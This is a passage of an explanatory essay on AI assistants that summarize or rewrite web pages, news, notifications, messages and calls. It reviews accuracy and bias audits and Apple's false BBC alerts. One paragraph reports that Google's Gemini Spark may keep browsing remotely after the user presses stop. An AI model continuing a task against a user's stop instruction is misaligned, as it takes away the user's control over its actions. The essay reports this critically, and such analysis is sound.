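With the Gemini panel in Chrome, the resident's own browser fetches and displays the city's page as usual, with the summary beside it. Google says the assistant starts only when the user clicks its icon or uses a keyboard shortcut. Chrome then shares the current tab by default, and a glowing underline marks each tab Gemini is using. The original page stays visible, so she can check the summary against it and see that Harbor Road is red. The ChatGPT extension for Chrome, which The Indian Express describes as a direct competitor to this panel, also works with the page that is already open. Phones have less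 room, and Gadget Hacks reports that the Gemini panel on Android slides up over the page.

Auto browse also works in the user's own Chrome, but in separate tabs. The user describes a task, reviews Gemini's plan and presses a button to start, and Gemini chooses which websites to visit. Jacobs reports in *Google introduces agentic AI browsing to Chrome with "Auto Browse"* that the agent's tabs carry an animated icon and the user doesn't need to watch them. The agent's interactions with each page go to Google's servers, where Gemini models process them. The encrypted connection from the city's website still ends at the resident's computer, but the notice's content then goes to Google.

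Here the original is on the resident's computer but usually not in front of her. If she decides to look, she can switch to the agent's tab or open her browsing history, where Chrome marks the sites Gemini visited. She can then check the answer against the page the agent used, in the same browser and with the same accounts signed in.

Google's list of steps that auto browse should confirm with the user first also includes submitting a form and sending a message. These checks mostly concern what the agent does to other people's systems and the user's data. The list doesn't include opening last year's notice or skipping the last paragraph of this year's.

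With OpenAI's cloud browser, the resident's device never fetches the page. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that the browser also doesn't use the accounts already signed in on that device. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* describes how the browser signs its requests so that websites can verify they come from ChatGPT. A website can therefore recognize the visitor as automated and refuse it.

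At first, the cloud browser worked only on public pages. Since August 25, 2026, it has also been able to sign in to websites, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*. The user types the password, which OpenAI says the model never sees, and the signed-in session remains on a computer at OpenAI. People can therefore also get information from private sources, such as a water account, through the cloud browser.

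In this arrangement, the resident gets ChatGPT's report instead of the original page. She can sometimes take control of the remote browser to see the page there, but MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* found this unreliable, and the screen for taking over sometimes froze. She can always open the city's address on her own device, but the city may have changed the notice since the agent's visit.

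It isn't always obvious which computer opened a page. OpenAI says the browser in its desktop app, unlike its cloud browser, runs inside the app, where the user can follow along. Google's agent Gemini Spark can change computers partway through a task. *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome* (Coimbra and Dsilva, 2026) announced that Spark could work in the user's own browser, but if the user turns the computer off before the task is finished, Spark may continue in a remote browser. It may also do so after the user presses the button that stops it from browsing, because Gemini then looks for another way to continue. Canceling the task completely takes a separate step.

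### Screens that the assistant composes

In all three arrangements, the city's page still opens in a browser somewhere. An operating system could instead take information from several apps and present it on a new screen of its own. Siri AI does this on a small scale when it extracts a door code from a text message. *AOHP* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research version of Android built around this idea.

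One system creates "generated entrances". An entrance for shopping, for instance, searches several stores, puts the product details into a common form, applies the user's size and budget, and offers one screen where the user can compare and buy products without opening any store's app.

Each entrance has three parts. A task schema defines what the user wants to do, such as "compare shoes under a budget". A service graph connects the task to functions in particular apps. The agent uses a direct software connection to an app where one exists. Otherwise, it operates the app's screen, on a virtual display in the background if necessary. A presentation policy determines which intermediate results the user sees and which stay inside the agent.

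An assistant that handles household alerts could combine the city's app, a neighbor's message and an email from the water company into one line, "Boil water for 5 minutes". Its rules for presenting information would determine whether the exception for red streets appeared below that line. Unlike a reader using a side panel, the resident would not have the originals on screen to compare.

Zhao and colleagues have a reasonable argument for composed screens. Ordinary apps show people what the developers chose, which can be tedious and distracting and can bias what people perceive. For example, a store may put the products it most wants to sell at the top, and a screen that compares several stores could be fairer. But the operating system's agent then chooses what to show, and a user who sees only the result may find it hard to tell what the agent left out.

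The paper claims that its design can personalize an entrance "without hiding consequential decisions", and the design requires the user to confirm a purchase before it is made. Confirmation works for actions, which software can recognize fairly easily. A rule for recognizing the consequential clause in a public notice is harder to write, because which clause matters depends on where the reader lives.

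The evidence so far comes from a prototype and 30 tasks the researchers wrote themselves. The same agent fully solved 20 tasks on the modified system and 13 on ordinary Android, with average completion rates of 75.56% and 54.44%. On the 11 tasks it solved on both systems, it needed about half as much text processing on the modified one. In one task, the agent had to combine an arrival date from a calendar, a shopping list from text messages and a spending total from a file into three lines. The tests measured whether the agent finished such tasks, how much processing they required and whether private data stayed protected, but not whether composed screens omitted something the user needed.

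The modified system still runs ordinary Android apps, so its user could open the city's own app and read the whole notice. But a composed screen that looks complete gives her no reason to.

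## What browser summaries change in the news

The summary that failed the Harbor Road resident was invented, so it can't show how often real assistants lose or change something. The best measurements so far come from news. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, had Chrome, Edge and Comet each summarize the same 13,777 political articles and compared all 41,331 summaries with the originals. Such summaries are on-request mediation.

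The researchers chose 15 US outlets, five each from the left, center and right, including The Guardian, Reuters and Fox News. They drew 1,000 articles from each, published between January 2024 and June 2025. In February and March 2026, a script opened every article in each browser, used the browser's standard summary function and saved the result. It started a new conversation for each article so that earlier articles couldn't affect the summary. It used paid subscriptions for outlets behind a paywall.

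Earlier studies mostly asked chatbots news questions or gave them custom instructions for summarizing. Opening live pages in real browsers also tests how the browser captures and trims the page and how the company's hidden system prompt affects the summary, so the results are closer to what readers get.

The final sample contains only articles that all three browsers summarized. The researchers had considered including Breitbart and ZeroHedge, but the browsers consistently declined to summarize those sites, even though the articles were accessible. Chrome sometimes wrote a plausible summary when the page showed only a CAPTCHA, a test to check that a visitor is human. The researchers removed 628 such summaries from Chrome and seven each from Edge and Comet. The accuracy figures below exclude these summaries, so they may make Chrome look more accurate than it is.

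### How accurate the summaries were

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 graded the summaries one sentence at a time. It marked a sentence as supported only if the article backed every fact in it, as contradicted if the article conflicted with any fact, and as unverifiable if the article neither confirmed nor ruled out a fact.

In an average summary, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The other 14.7% were unverifiable. Edge did best, with 88.3% supported, followed by Comet with 83.4% and Chrome with 76.6%. The overall average gives the three browsers equal weight, although Chrome has far more users than the other two.

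An outlet's political leaning made no significant difference to accuracy. Accuracy varied more between individual outlets, from 87.0% for Reason to 79.0% for Fox News, with The Guardian close to the bottom at 79.6%.

The grader seems reliable enough for these comparisons because its labels matched human labels on 94% of 880 sentences. Two human annotators who separately labeled some of the same sentences agreed on only 87% of them, so some grades are matters of judgment.

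One annotator also sorted the errors in those 880 sentences, which came from 90 summaries, and found 19 contradicted sentences and 144 unverifiable ones. The table combines the two groups.

| Problem | Sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong attribution | 51 | One advocate's estimate of 200 immigration agents became a claim by local officials as well |
| Stretched meaning | 37 | An article said that keywords seemed to determine which books were removed; the summary added "rather than academic merit" |
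| Imprecise wording | 27 | "Has made few attempts" became "has not attempted" |
| Details from elsewhere on the page | 19 | The name of a city came from the title of an embedded video |
| Accurate background added | 19 | The summary explained that two stock indexes were Indian |
| Made-up claim | 9 | The summary invented a reason for Donald Trump's refusal to give a date |
| Correction of the article | 1 | The summary gave the right title for a book that the article had misnamed |

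About a quarter of these sentences did little harm because they added true background, used another part of the page or corrected the article. In the other 124, about one in seven of all the sentences checked, the assistant misstated, stretched or invented something.

Xia and colleagues describe most of the inaccuracies as relatively minor, which is fair for political news, but the same errors could matter more in a public notice. Many wrong attributions arose when the assistant combined two statements. If one person said X and another said Y, the summary might attribute both X and Y to each of them. If a city told one street to boil its water and another to use bottled water, a summary that combined the instructions this way could be dangerous.

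Made-up claims appeared in about 1% of sentences, but the nine cases were in nine different summaries, so one in ten of the 90 summaries contained a made-up claim. Because the sample is small, the true rate per summary could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%.

### The odds for a ten-sentence summary

A reader sees the whole summary and usually can't tell which sentences are wrong. The hand-checked summaries averaged almost ten sentences, so ten is a realistic length for calculating the odds that a summary contains an error.

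Suppose each sentence has an 82.8% chance of being supported, and an error in one sentence makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all ten are supported is 0.828 multiplied by itself ten times:

0.828¹⁰ ≈ 0.15

About 15% of summaries would then be fully supported. The same method gives the chance of at least one contradiction. Each sentence has a 97.5% chance of avoiding one, so the result is:

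1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 0.22

About 22% of summaries would contain a sentence that the article contradicts, even though only one sentence in 40 does.

In practice, errors aren't independent, because all the sentences in a summary come from the same article and the same capture of the page. A confusing article or a missing paragraph can cause errors in several sentences at once. The errors are then concentrated in fewer summaries, so more summaries are fully supported than the calculation predicts. Summaries also vary in length, and a short one has fewer sentences that could be wrong.

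The audit's appendix reports how many summaries were in fact fully supported, which makes it possible to test the calculation for each browser.

| Browser | Sentences supported | Fully supported summaries, if errors were independent | Fully supported summaries, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 88.3% | 29% | 25.3% |
| Comet | 83.4% | 16% | 42.1% |
| Chrome | 76.6% | 7% | 12.1% |

The measured average across the three browsers is about 26%, well above the estimated 15%. Comet accounts for most of the difference. Its errors may be concentrated in fewer summaries, or many of its summaries may be short. At Comet's error rate, about 40% of five-sentence summaries would be fully supported.

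Edge therefore has the most accurate sentences, but Comet has the most summaries without any errors. A reader who relies on a summary without checking it would probably care more about the second measure. But more than half of Comet's summaries still contained at least one sentence that the article didn't fully support.

The 22% estimate for contradictions seems about right or slightly high. The annotator found 19 contradicted sentences in 90 summaries, so at most 21% of the summaries contained one.

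### What the accuracy score leaves out

The grader checked only the sentences in a summary, so the score doesn't reflect omissions. The invented summary for Harbor Road could have scored 100%. An assistant could also get a perfect score by writing one safe sentence about a long article. The audit therefore can't show how often browsers drop an exception that matters to the reader.

The articles were also at least seven months old when the browsers summarized them. People mostly read news when it is new, and a model may handle an event differently if its training data included later coverage of it. The sample covers only political news in English from US outlets, so the results may not hold for a local notice or an article in Polish.

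### Why broadcasters found more problems

Public broadcasters had reached a much more negative conclusion a few months earlier. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, reports a study by 22 of the EBU's member broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. They asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common questions, such as "Who is the Pope?", and journalists rated 2,709 answers.

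The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, such as a cited page that didn't support the claim. Accuracy was a significant problem in 20% and missing context in 14%. Gemini had significant issues of some kind in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Gemini's poor result came mainly from sourcing. All four assistants had similar rates of significant accuracy problems, between 18% and 22%.

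The two studies tested different tasks. In the audit by Xia and colleagues, the browsers had to summarize the right article, which was already open. In the broadcasters' study, the assistants had to answer a question, which usually meant finding suitable pages, judging whether they were current and combining them. The broadcasters asked the assistants to use a particular organization's sources where possible, but did not give them an article.

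Many of the errors came from this extra work. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each gave a broadcaster an answer that named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April. Copilot's answer included the date of his death. Its answer about bird flu described a vaccine trial in Oxford as under way and cited a BBC article from 2006. An assistant summarizing an open page doesn't choose the page, so it can't pick an outdated one.

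More direct evidence comes from *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026). Over two weeks in February 2026, the researchers asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories, usually within a day of publication. More than 70% of the errors came from finding the wrong source or no relevant content. When a chatbot found the right source, it almost always extracted the right answer. The best systems answered more than 90% of the questions correctly, but scores fell by 16 to 17% on average when the researchers removed the answer options.

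These results suggest that a resident will usually get a more reliable answer by opening the city's notice and asking for a summary than by asking an assistant about the water, because she has already done the step at which the chatbots failed most often. The advantage may be smaller for a notice than for an article, because the tests asked about single facts and a resident may need every exception in the notice.

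The headline figures also use different units, which makes the gap look wider than it is. The broadcasters counted answers with at least one significant issue, while Xia and colleagues emphasize the share of sentences that were supported. When smaller issues are included, 81% of the answers the broadcasters checked had a problem. By the strictest measure in the browser audit, nearly three-quarters of the summaries had at least one sentence that the article didn't fully support. The two grading systems are too different for a precise comparison, especially since only the broadcasters counted missing context, but neither study shows that a typical AI text about the news is free of errors.

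Some of the remaining gap probably exists because AI tools improved between the studies. The broadcasters collected their answers in May and June 2025, about nine months before the browser audit. Among the answers the BBC collected, the share with significant issues fell from 51% in a similar test in December 2024 to 37% in the 2025 round.

The broadcasters also have an interest in the result because they want more control over how AI companies use their work. They are pressing regulators to enforce existing laws, according to EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025). This interest could influence a journalist's decision about whether missing context was significant, but it doesn't account for factual errors such as naming the wrong pope.

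### How summaries changed the political slant

Xia and colleagues measured political slant as well as accuracy. They had another OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, rate every article and summary on a five-point scale from far left to far right. They told it to judge the author's own framing and ignore quoted opinions.

Averaged across the browsers, 28.3% of left-leaning articles and 33.3% of right-leaning ones received a less slanted summary. Of the neutral articles, 94.7% received a neutral summary, so about 5% received a slanted one. The paper also reports a rate of 2.6%, which appears to be the average of the rates for left and right slants.

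Edge's summaries reduced the slant of 53% of right-leaning articles but only 34% of left-leaning ones. Chrome's did so for 28% of right-leaning and 30% of left-leaning articles, and Comet's for 19% and 21%; neither difference was significant. Comet also changed the overall mix very little. About 61% of the original articles were neutral, compared with 63% of Comet's summaries, 68% of Chrome's and 75% of Edge's.

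A second asymmetry appeared in all three browsers. They toned down 41.2% of articles that favored Republicans but only 22.6% of those that criticized Republicans. For Democrats, the figures were almost equal, at 34.9% and 33.3%.

The researchers read 20 articles and their 60 summaries to find out why. Articles that favored a party often used flattering language or one-sided quotations, which a summary can easily drop. Critical articles tended to contain specific complaints about a politician or policy, and a summary without those complaints would leave out the story. Criticism of Democrats was also more often a side theme in an article praising Republicans, where a summary could play it down.

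This explanation is plausible for the difference all three browsers share, though it rests on a small sample. It can't explain why Edge stood out, because every browser summarized the same articles. Edge usually introduced its summary as "clear, concise", but called it "neutral" instead in 6.6% of summaries of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% of summaries of pro-Democratic ones. The researchers conclude that Edge may be biased toward toning down pro-Republican content. They couldn't identify the cause because they couldn't see Microsoft's system prompt or the model's training.

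The direction of the shift also depended on the topic. The browsers gave neutral articles about immigration a left-leaning summary in 10% of cases and a right-leaning one in 2%. On guns, they reduced the slant of left-leaning articles more often than that of right-leaning ones. In an older study, *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral* (Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, 2024), several models summarized 20,344 articles on five disputed issues. Their summaries consistently leaned pro-Democratic, most strongly on gun control. The methods differ, but the contrast on guns is a reason not to assume that today's products lean the way older models did.

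A model's judgment of political slant is less certain than its judgment of facts. In a check of 25 articles and their summaries, GPT-5.2 matched a human annotator's rating 80% of the time, about as often as two human annotators agreed. *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) found that nine models tended toward the center both when rating articles and when summarizing them. If GPT-5.2 has the same tendency, it could have missed mild slant in both the articles and the summaries.

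### Anger, fear and dropped context

The summaries changed the articles' anger more than their political slant. Nearly 60% of the articles expressed some anger, compared with 41% of Comet's summaries, 33% of Chrome's and 20% of Edge's. On average, the browsers reduced the anger in 56.1% of angry articles and added anger to 2.3% of the others.

The browsers reduced fear less often, in 21.2% of fearful articles, and introduced it in 11.7% of articles that had none. In Comet, the two rates were close, at 17% and 14%.

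Xia and colleagues read 70 articles that expressed no fear but whose three summaries all did. Shortening the text had often removed the hedges and background that softened a claim. One MSNBC article discussed a promised payment to US taxpayers over 20 paragraphs, with quotations from both sides and detailed arithmetic. Its summaries opened with the claim that the checks were almost certainly not going to happen. Another article first reported that a fire was under control and then described how it had started. Its summaries put the outbreak first, so readers learned of the danger before they learned that the fire was under control.

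Both versions could get every fact about the fire right and receive the same accuracy score. But in a public notice, the order of the facts can determine what someone does. If a summary of the city's page began with bacteria in the reservoir and ended by saying the city had lifted its boil-water notice, a resident who read only the first sentence would keep boiling her water.

The summaries were also clearer than the originals for 80.3% of unclear articles and more impersonal for 72.7% of articles with a personal tone, according to a classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories. But 78% of the most engaging articles got a less engaging summary, because the browsers replaced vivid writing with dense, formulaic prose.

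### Calmer news or missing emphasis

These changes could be good for readers. Xia and colleagues point out that partisan news can deepen hostility between parties, and that constant negativity lowers people's well-being and drives some of them away from news. Someone who gives up on an angry 2,000-word article might read a calm ten-sentence summary of it.

The evidence that calmer wording itself helps is fairly weak. In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) showed about 180 Americans news articles that language models had rewritten in a neutral or an extreme tone, with balanced or one-sided framing. According to the abstract, the extreme tone caused more negative emotion and made readers trust the article less. The introduction, however, describes the effects of tone as minimal and those of framing as larger. The participants also read full articles, so the results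 may not apply to short summaries.

The case against neutralizing an article's tone is that a journalist's emphasis carries information. Readers of an angry article about a water company that hid test results can tell that the reporter considers this a scandal. A summary could include the same dates and measurements but make the concealment sound like a routine delay. Strong language can also reveal a writer's bias. If a summary removes that language, readers may mistake a partisan's choice of facts for a neutral account.

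*Beyond the Summary* (2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, draws on observations inside a local television newsroom. It argues that AI summaries reproduce the form of journalism but leave out the human work of turning plausible information into something a community can trust.

Which side is right depends partly on why someone asks for the summary. Someone who wants to know what happened may be better off without the author's slant, provided the summary keeps the facts, but someone who wants to know what a newspaper said needs the slant too. Xia and colleagues give an example in which Comet wrote that an article "argues that blaming Trump" for something is misleading. Edge wrote that the same article "discusses whether Trump is responsible" before getting to its argument. Edge's version is more neutral, but Comet's is closer to the source, which makes it more useful to someone who has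 gone there to check a claim.

The browsers' summaries kept the slant of about 70% of slanted articles. They lost more of the anger and vivid writing, so a reader who sees only a calm summary can't tell whether the original was calm too.

Nobody has yet shown how these changes affect readers' opinions, and the browser audit did not test this, but an experiment on search results suggests that they could matter. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Spiro, 2025) reports that 2,004 people saw mock search pages on disputed topics, some with an AI summary that emphasized either benefits or harms. People who saw a summary moved toward its position on the issue and on related policies, compared with people who saw none. Those summaries were deliberately one-sided, so the smaller shifts in browser summaries would probably affect any one reader less. These findings do not settle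 whether readers then open the original and correct the impression.

Models can also keep more of an author's emphasis if developers instruct them to. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah, 2025) describes a method for preserving an article's moral framing, which is how it presents an event as right or wrong. In tests with software, crowd workers and experts, the summaries kept more of that framing without losing overall quality. A browser company could adopt such a method, but its assistant would then sometimes sound as partisan as the page it summarizes.

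## Notifications, headlines and translations rewritten without a request

Browser summaries appear when a reader asks for them, but an iPhone can rewrite a news alert before the owner sees it. The alert appears on the lock screen under the news organization's logo, but nobody at that organization wrote the text. The same software also shortens texts and emails from people the owner knows.

### How an iPhone shortens a stack of alerts

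Apple first tested notification summaries in its own Mail and Messages apps. In August 2024 it extended them to every app, as MacRumors' *iOS 18.1 Beta Now Offers Notification Summaries for All Apps* (2024) reported. During setup, users could choose to have the phone summarize all their notifications or only those from certain apps. After that, the summaries arrive without further request.

Suppose the resident has installed her city's alert app, and it sends her three alerts in an afternoon: one announcing the boil-water notice, one correcting the list of streets, and one listing where to collect bottled water. The phone stacks the alerts because they come from the same app. A language model on the phone then summarizes them in a short text, which appears on top of the stack in place of the separate previews. If she taps it, she sees the three alerts as the city wrote them. According to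 iDownloadBlog's *How to turn off Apple Intelligence Notification Summary on iOS and Mac*, the feature can also shorten a single long message, even when it appears as a banner on an unlocked phone.

The model has about three billion parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output. This makes it small enough to run on the phone, which helps with privacy because the alerts don't have to go to a server. *Apple Intelligence finally got smart* (Lane, 2026) explains that the model rewrites the title and text of each notification, so it can't look up a missing detail in the article behind a headline. If the second alert says only "Correction: Quay Street, not Bay Street", the model has to infer from the first alert what is being corrected.

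Notification summaries are often very short. TechRadar's *How to turn off Apple Intelligence Notification summaries* describes how Nick Spreen, a software engineer, learned from the summary "No longer in a relationship; wants belongings from the apartment" that his girlfriend had left him. The summary left out how she had put it.

### The false alert under the BBC's name

Apple launched the feature in the UK in December 2024. Within days, some iPhone owners saw an alert with the BBC's logo that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself, and the BBC had not reported that he had. According to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, the alert combined three stories, and its other two items, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate. Those items probably made the false one more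 believable to readers who recognized them as true.

A similar error had appeared on November 21, when a summary of three New York Times alerts included the words "Netanyahu arrested". The International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest, but nobody had arrested him. The BBC could not independently verify the screenshot of the summary, and the newspaper declined to comment. If the screenshot is real, the model changed a warrant into an arrest when it shortened the headline.

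Headlines are especially easy to damage in this way because an editor has already cut every word that seemed unnecessary. Readers raised this objection in comments on MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025), and one thought notification summaries were useful for batches of messages or emails but not for news, since headlines are already summaries written by people.

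The BBC complained to Apple in December. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, also complained and urged the company to disable the feature, according to MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries* (2024). Apple did not respond to the BBC until January. In a statement printed in Android Authority's *Here's how Apple will 'fix' the iPhone's false AI notification summary problem* (2025), the company pointed out that the summaries were optional, that an icon identified them and that the original was "a quick tap away". Apple promised an update to make it clearer when a reader was looking at a summary.

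This was a weak defense. Tapping does bring back the original, but people read a lock screen so that they don't have to open everything on it. The icon was also small, and readers identified the source by the BBC's logo. A clearer label would have helped them recognize a summary, but it wouldn't have made the summary more accurate.

Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) lists two other false alerts that carried the BBC's logo. One declared Luke Littler the winner of the world darts final before he had played it, and the other claimed that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. Journalists and social media users also reported faulty summaries of Sky News and Washington Post headlines.

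In mid-January 2025, Apple suspended the summaries for all news and entertainment apps, starting with test versions of iOS 18.3. It kept them for other apps but put them in italics, added a warning about errors to the settings, and let people turn off summaries for an app from the lock screen.

Reporters Without Borders wanted Apple to keep the feature off "until there is zero risk it will publish inaccurate headlines". No language model can meet that standard. Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, said in BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* that companies have no systematic way to guarantee that a model won't make things up, apart from human oversight. Applied strictly, the demand would have permanently ended the feature for news.

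### How news summaries came back

Apple brought the news summaries back with iOS 26 in the fall of 2025, with more warnings. People who turn them on see a red notice that summarization "may change the meaning of the original headlines", according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds*. Each news summary also carries the permanent label "Summarized by Apple Intelligence". The first time one appears, the phone asks whether to keep summarizing that app's notifications or turn the summaries off, according to 9to5Mac's *Here's what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26*.

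Reports differ on whether news summaries are on by default. Ars Technica described a screen where users turn summaries on or off for news and entertainment apps, for communication and social apps, and for everything else. But iDownloadBlog's *iOS 26 beta 4 revives AI-summarized news notifications on your iPhone* reported that news summaries would come on automatically for anyone who turned on Apple Intelligence. Both described a test version. If iDownloadBlog is right, some readers will have been getting rewritten headlines without choosing them, though the label and the one-time question make the change easier to notice.

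Apps outside the news category get only the italics. A city's alert app probably belongs in this group, as do text messages, so a reader who doesn't know what the italics mean has little else to show that AI rewrote the text. A news headline about a darts final would therefore get a clearer label than a city's alert about drinking water, even though a mistake in the alert would be more serious.

Apple has improved the models as well as the labels. It reports that in its own tests, human graders preferred text from the latest version of its basic on-device model for 45.6% of prompts and text from the 2025 version for 23.3%. The tests covered general writing tasks, and the published results don't include a separate figure for notification summaries, so they don't show how often a summary is wrong. Reviewers' opinions are mixed. After about a month with iOS 26, a 9to5Mac writer found the news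 summaries better than before, while TechRadar's *I've disabled this iOS 26 Apple Intelligence feature* said they still weren't ready.

iOS 27 still has notification summaries, but users can turn them off or choose which apps they cover, according to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*. *Mandatory Apple Intelligence* (2026) reports that Apple appears to have removed the switch for Apple Intelligence as a whole from its 2026 systems.

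### What an audit of the model found

The nonprofit AI Forensics ran the most detailed independent test of the model behind the summaries. It published the results as *On-Device Foundational Biases* in February 2026, before Apple's latest models came out.

The researchers wrote 200 fictional news stories that mentioned a person's ethnicity, each in four versions with a white, Black, Hispanic or Asian protagonist. The model summarized every version ten times, producing 8,000 summaries. The summaries kept the protagonist's ethnicity 53% of the time when the protagonist was white, 64% when Black, 86% when Hispanic and 89% when Asian, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*.

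Each of these summaries can be accurate. "Man arrested after fire" is a correct summary of a story about a white man. But someone who reads many such summaries would see ethnicity mentioned much more often for some groups than for others, even though the original stories always mentioned it. Tapping through to one original wouldn't reveal this pattern, because it only appears across many summaries.

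Another test used more than 70,000 short scenarios about two people with different jobs and a pronoun that could refer to either of them. A faithful summary would leave the pronoun ambiguous. The model assigned it to one of the two people in 77% of cases, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes, such as taking "she" to mean the nurse or "he" to mean the surgeon. About half of all the summaries therefore made an unsupported claim that matched a stereotype.

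This kind of error matters even when no stereotype is involved. Suppose a neighbor texts the resident, "The plumber spoke to the city inspector, and he thinks the water is safe." "He" could be either man. If the summary reads "Inspector thinks water is safe", the resident may take it as an official assurance and stop boiling her water, even though the opinion may have been the plumber's.

The researchers also wrote 900 ambiguous scenarios about other social characteristics. In one, one of two clients had tested positive for something and one was gay, but the text didn't say which client had the positive result. Apple's model assigned it to the gay client. The model invented a link like this in 15% of cases, and 72% of those links matched a common prejudice. Google's Gemma3-1B, which is a third of the size, invented links in 6% of cases, and 59% of them matched a prejudice. Since the smaller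 model made fewer of these errors, Apple can't blame them on the limited size of a model that has to fit on a phone.

AppleInsider's *Apple's AI summaries include racial, gender biases* emphasizes that the researchers made their texts ambiguous on purpose and accessed Apple's model through developer tools. They didn't test live notifications, where Apple's software may add different instructions. Most real messages are also less ambiguous. The 77% therefore measures how the model handles ambiguity, and the share of everyday summaries with an invented fact is probably much lower.

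### Whether the sender can refuse

According to Lane, Apple doesn't let the sender of a notification opt out of the summary or tell the model how to write it. Developers can still influence which of their alerts the phone stacks together, and they can mark an alert as time-sensitive, which helps it get past the modes people use to silence their phones.

Lane wrote her post for Courier, which sells software for sending notifications, and the post ends with an advertisement for it. Courier benefits if its customers worry about Apple's summaries, but the BBC's experience supports her on this point. If the BBC could have switched off the summaries of its own alerts, it would hardly have needed to complain to Apple and wait several weeks for an answer.

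Lane advises senders to put the main point first, limit each alert to one idea and make sure it makes sense by itself. This would help the city only up to a point. In the invented notice from Harbor Road, most residents had to boil their water, while those on two streets had to use bottled water. If the city sends the two instructions as separate alerts, the phone may stack them and merge them into one line. If it puts both in one alert, the phone may shorten the longer message. The city can't see which version reached the lock screen.

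The phone can also silence alerts. In a mode called Reduce Interruptions, which the user has to turn on, Apple Intelligence judges which notifications might need immediate attention and silences the less important ones. Apple's example of an urgent message is a text about an early pickup from daycare. Alerts from any person or app the user has allowed always get through. If she hasn't added the city's app, the model decides whether a correction to a list of streets is urgent enough to interrupt her.

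### Messages, mail and replies between people

People who distrust what they read online often ask someone they know. The resident might text a neighbor who works for the water department, and she would expect his answer to be in his own words.

Her phone may shorten that answer before she sees it. According to Apple, the Messages app can show a summary of unread messages under each conversation in the list. Apple's feature page says Mail users can see summaries in the inbox without opening the emails. Opening the conversation or email shows the original. The neighbor can't prevent the summaries, because the resident's phone settings control them, and he may not know that she uses them. When Apple suspended news summaries in 2025, it kept summarizing personal messages.

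A group chat is harder to summarize than a news alert because people interrupt and correct each other. One neighbor may write "boil it for one minute", and another may reply "no, the notice says five". A summary that reports only "Neighbors discuss boiling water for one minute" would describe the conversation roughly correctly but give the wrong boiling time. But without a summary, someone who returns to 60 unread messages might read none of them.

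A model may also have helped write the reply to a message. Smart Reply in Messages offers responses the user can send with little or no typing. Apple says Writing Tools, which is available nearly everywhere people type, can rewrite a message until its author is happy with the tone and wording. A test version of iOS 27.2 also includes "suggested actions" from Siri AI in Messages, according to *If Apple's AI suggestions in Messages annoys you, there's a solution* (Lovejoy, 2026).

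The mediation is on-request for the neighbor, who chose to send the suggested reply, but automatic for the resident, who receives what looks like an ordinary text. She can't tap to see an original in his own words, because he never wrote one. If he also adjusts the tone with Writing Tools, the reply may lose any stiff phrasing that would have made her suspicious.

The neighbor's approval still helps if he knows the correct boiling time and reads the draft carefully, because he will fix any mistake and his answer will be as good as one he typed. But if he is busy and taps the first suggestion, the resident will treat a model's guess as advice from someone at the water department.

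Even a message that the neighbor composes himself passes through a model if he dictates it. When Apple compared its new dictation system with the old one, people judged how well each captured the speaker's meaning and how it handled hesitations, layout and style. They preferred the new system overall in 44.7% of comparisons and the old one in 17.6%. Cleaning up hesitations makes a message easier to read, but it can also remove doubt, as it would if "um, five minutes, I think" became "five minutes".

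### Phone calls and live translation

In an ordinary phone call between two people who speak the same language, the resident still hears the words the other person chose and can ask follow-up questions. But phones now offer AI features for calls too. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 26 lists the translation of messages, calls and conversations under Apple Intelligence, and the iOS 27 edition has instructions for seeing translations during phone calls and using Live Translation in FaceTime. People can also record and transcribe a call, and Apple Intelligence can then summarize the transcript.

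Of these features, live translation changes the original the most. It typically turns speech into text, translates the text, and then displays the translation or reads it aloud, so an error in transcription carries over into the translation. If the software misses the word "not" when a city employee says "do not drink it, even after boiling", the caller may get a fluent translation with the opposite meaning.

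The caller may have no way to notice a missed word. She can tap a summarized alert to read the original in her own language. She may also be able to hear the original voice on a translated call, but she doesn't understand the language. She can ask the employee to rephrase an instruction, or she can repeat it back and ask for a yes or no. These checks go through the same software, but it is less likely to miss the same word twice.

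Translation also differs from the other cases because some people may have no alternative to it. A resident who turns off notification summaries can read every alert herself, but if she can't speak the city's language and turns off translation, she may get no answer at all. A translated call is a large improvement for her, particularly if the city hasn't published its notice in her language.

The cases differ in how easily the recipient can get back to the original and whether she knows there is one:

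| What the person receives | Can she get the original? | Is it labelled? | Can the sender refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
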